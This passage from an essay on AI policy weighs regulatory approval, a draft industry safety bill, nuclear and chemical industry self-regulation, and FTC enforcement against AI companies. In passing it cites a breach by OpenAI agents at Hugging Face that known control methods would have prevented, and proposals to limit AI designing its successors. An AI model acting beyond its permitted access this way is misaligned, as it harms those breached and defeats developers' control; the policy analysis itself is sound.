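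Capture can also produce a rule that is too weak. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe would justify a great deal of precaution, but nobody could show that it was imminent. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Amodei's later proposals sound tougher, but how much they would restrain Anthropic depends on what the government has to prove before it can act.

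A deeper problem with approval is that regulators may not be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If they approve a dangerous model, people may trust it more than they would have without the approval. Regulators can still check whether a company has taken basic precautions. Known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and an inspector could have noticed that OpenAI wasn't using them. That inspection would have had to happen before release, though, because the agents were still inside the company. California's recommendations cover training and development as well as release. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

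The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and strong legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Any such bill would still need President Trump's signature.

### Why nuclear operators policed one another

Companies could also agree to inspect each other, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island through an institute whose history Joseph Rees tells in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). They did so because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the regulator against all of them, and under the Price-Anderson Act they would have shared the bill.

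They also had little to gain from another operator's failure. Most sold electricity in separate territories at prices the state controlled, so they weren't competing for customers and could share what they knew about safety. The institute graded every plant, and chief executives heard the grades in front of their peers. The operators' mutual insurance company charged more to insure plants with poor grades. If all that failed, the institute could leave a stubborn member to the government regulator, which had the power to close the plant.

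AI companies have the shared fear but lack most of the other conditions. They compete fiercely, and one company's scandal can send customers to another. Their closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2025 it announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how it works unclear. Sharing information is also a much weaker check than grading each other.

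Without penalties, a safety programme can have little effect, as the chemical industry shows. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members cut their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and perhaps more slowly. Poor performers could join to improve their reputation while changing very little.

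A government could require all AI companies to help pay for a disaster caused by any one of them, which would give them some of the same motives as nuclear operators. Each company would then want to know what its rivals were doing, and competition law would have to allow it to find out.

### Using the powers that already exist

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify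 in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

Investigators with subpoena power can obtain internal records that customers and investors never see, and a company can't limit their questions the way OpenAI limited those of its outside investigators. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC can use its power over deception most easily against companies that make promises, so a company that publishes detailed safety commitments is more exposed than one that says nothing about safety. The FTC can also call a practice unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This applies to silent companies too, but unfairness is harder to prove.

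The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of either kind. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A penalty that large would matter to any AI company, but seven years is a long time in an industry that replaces its models every few months.
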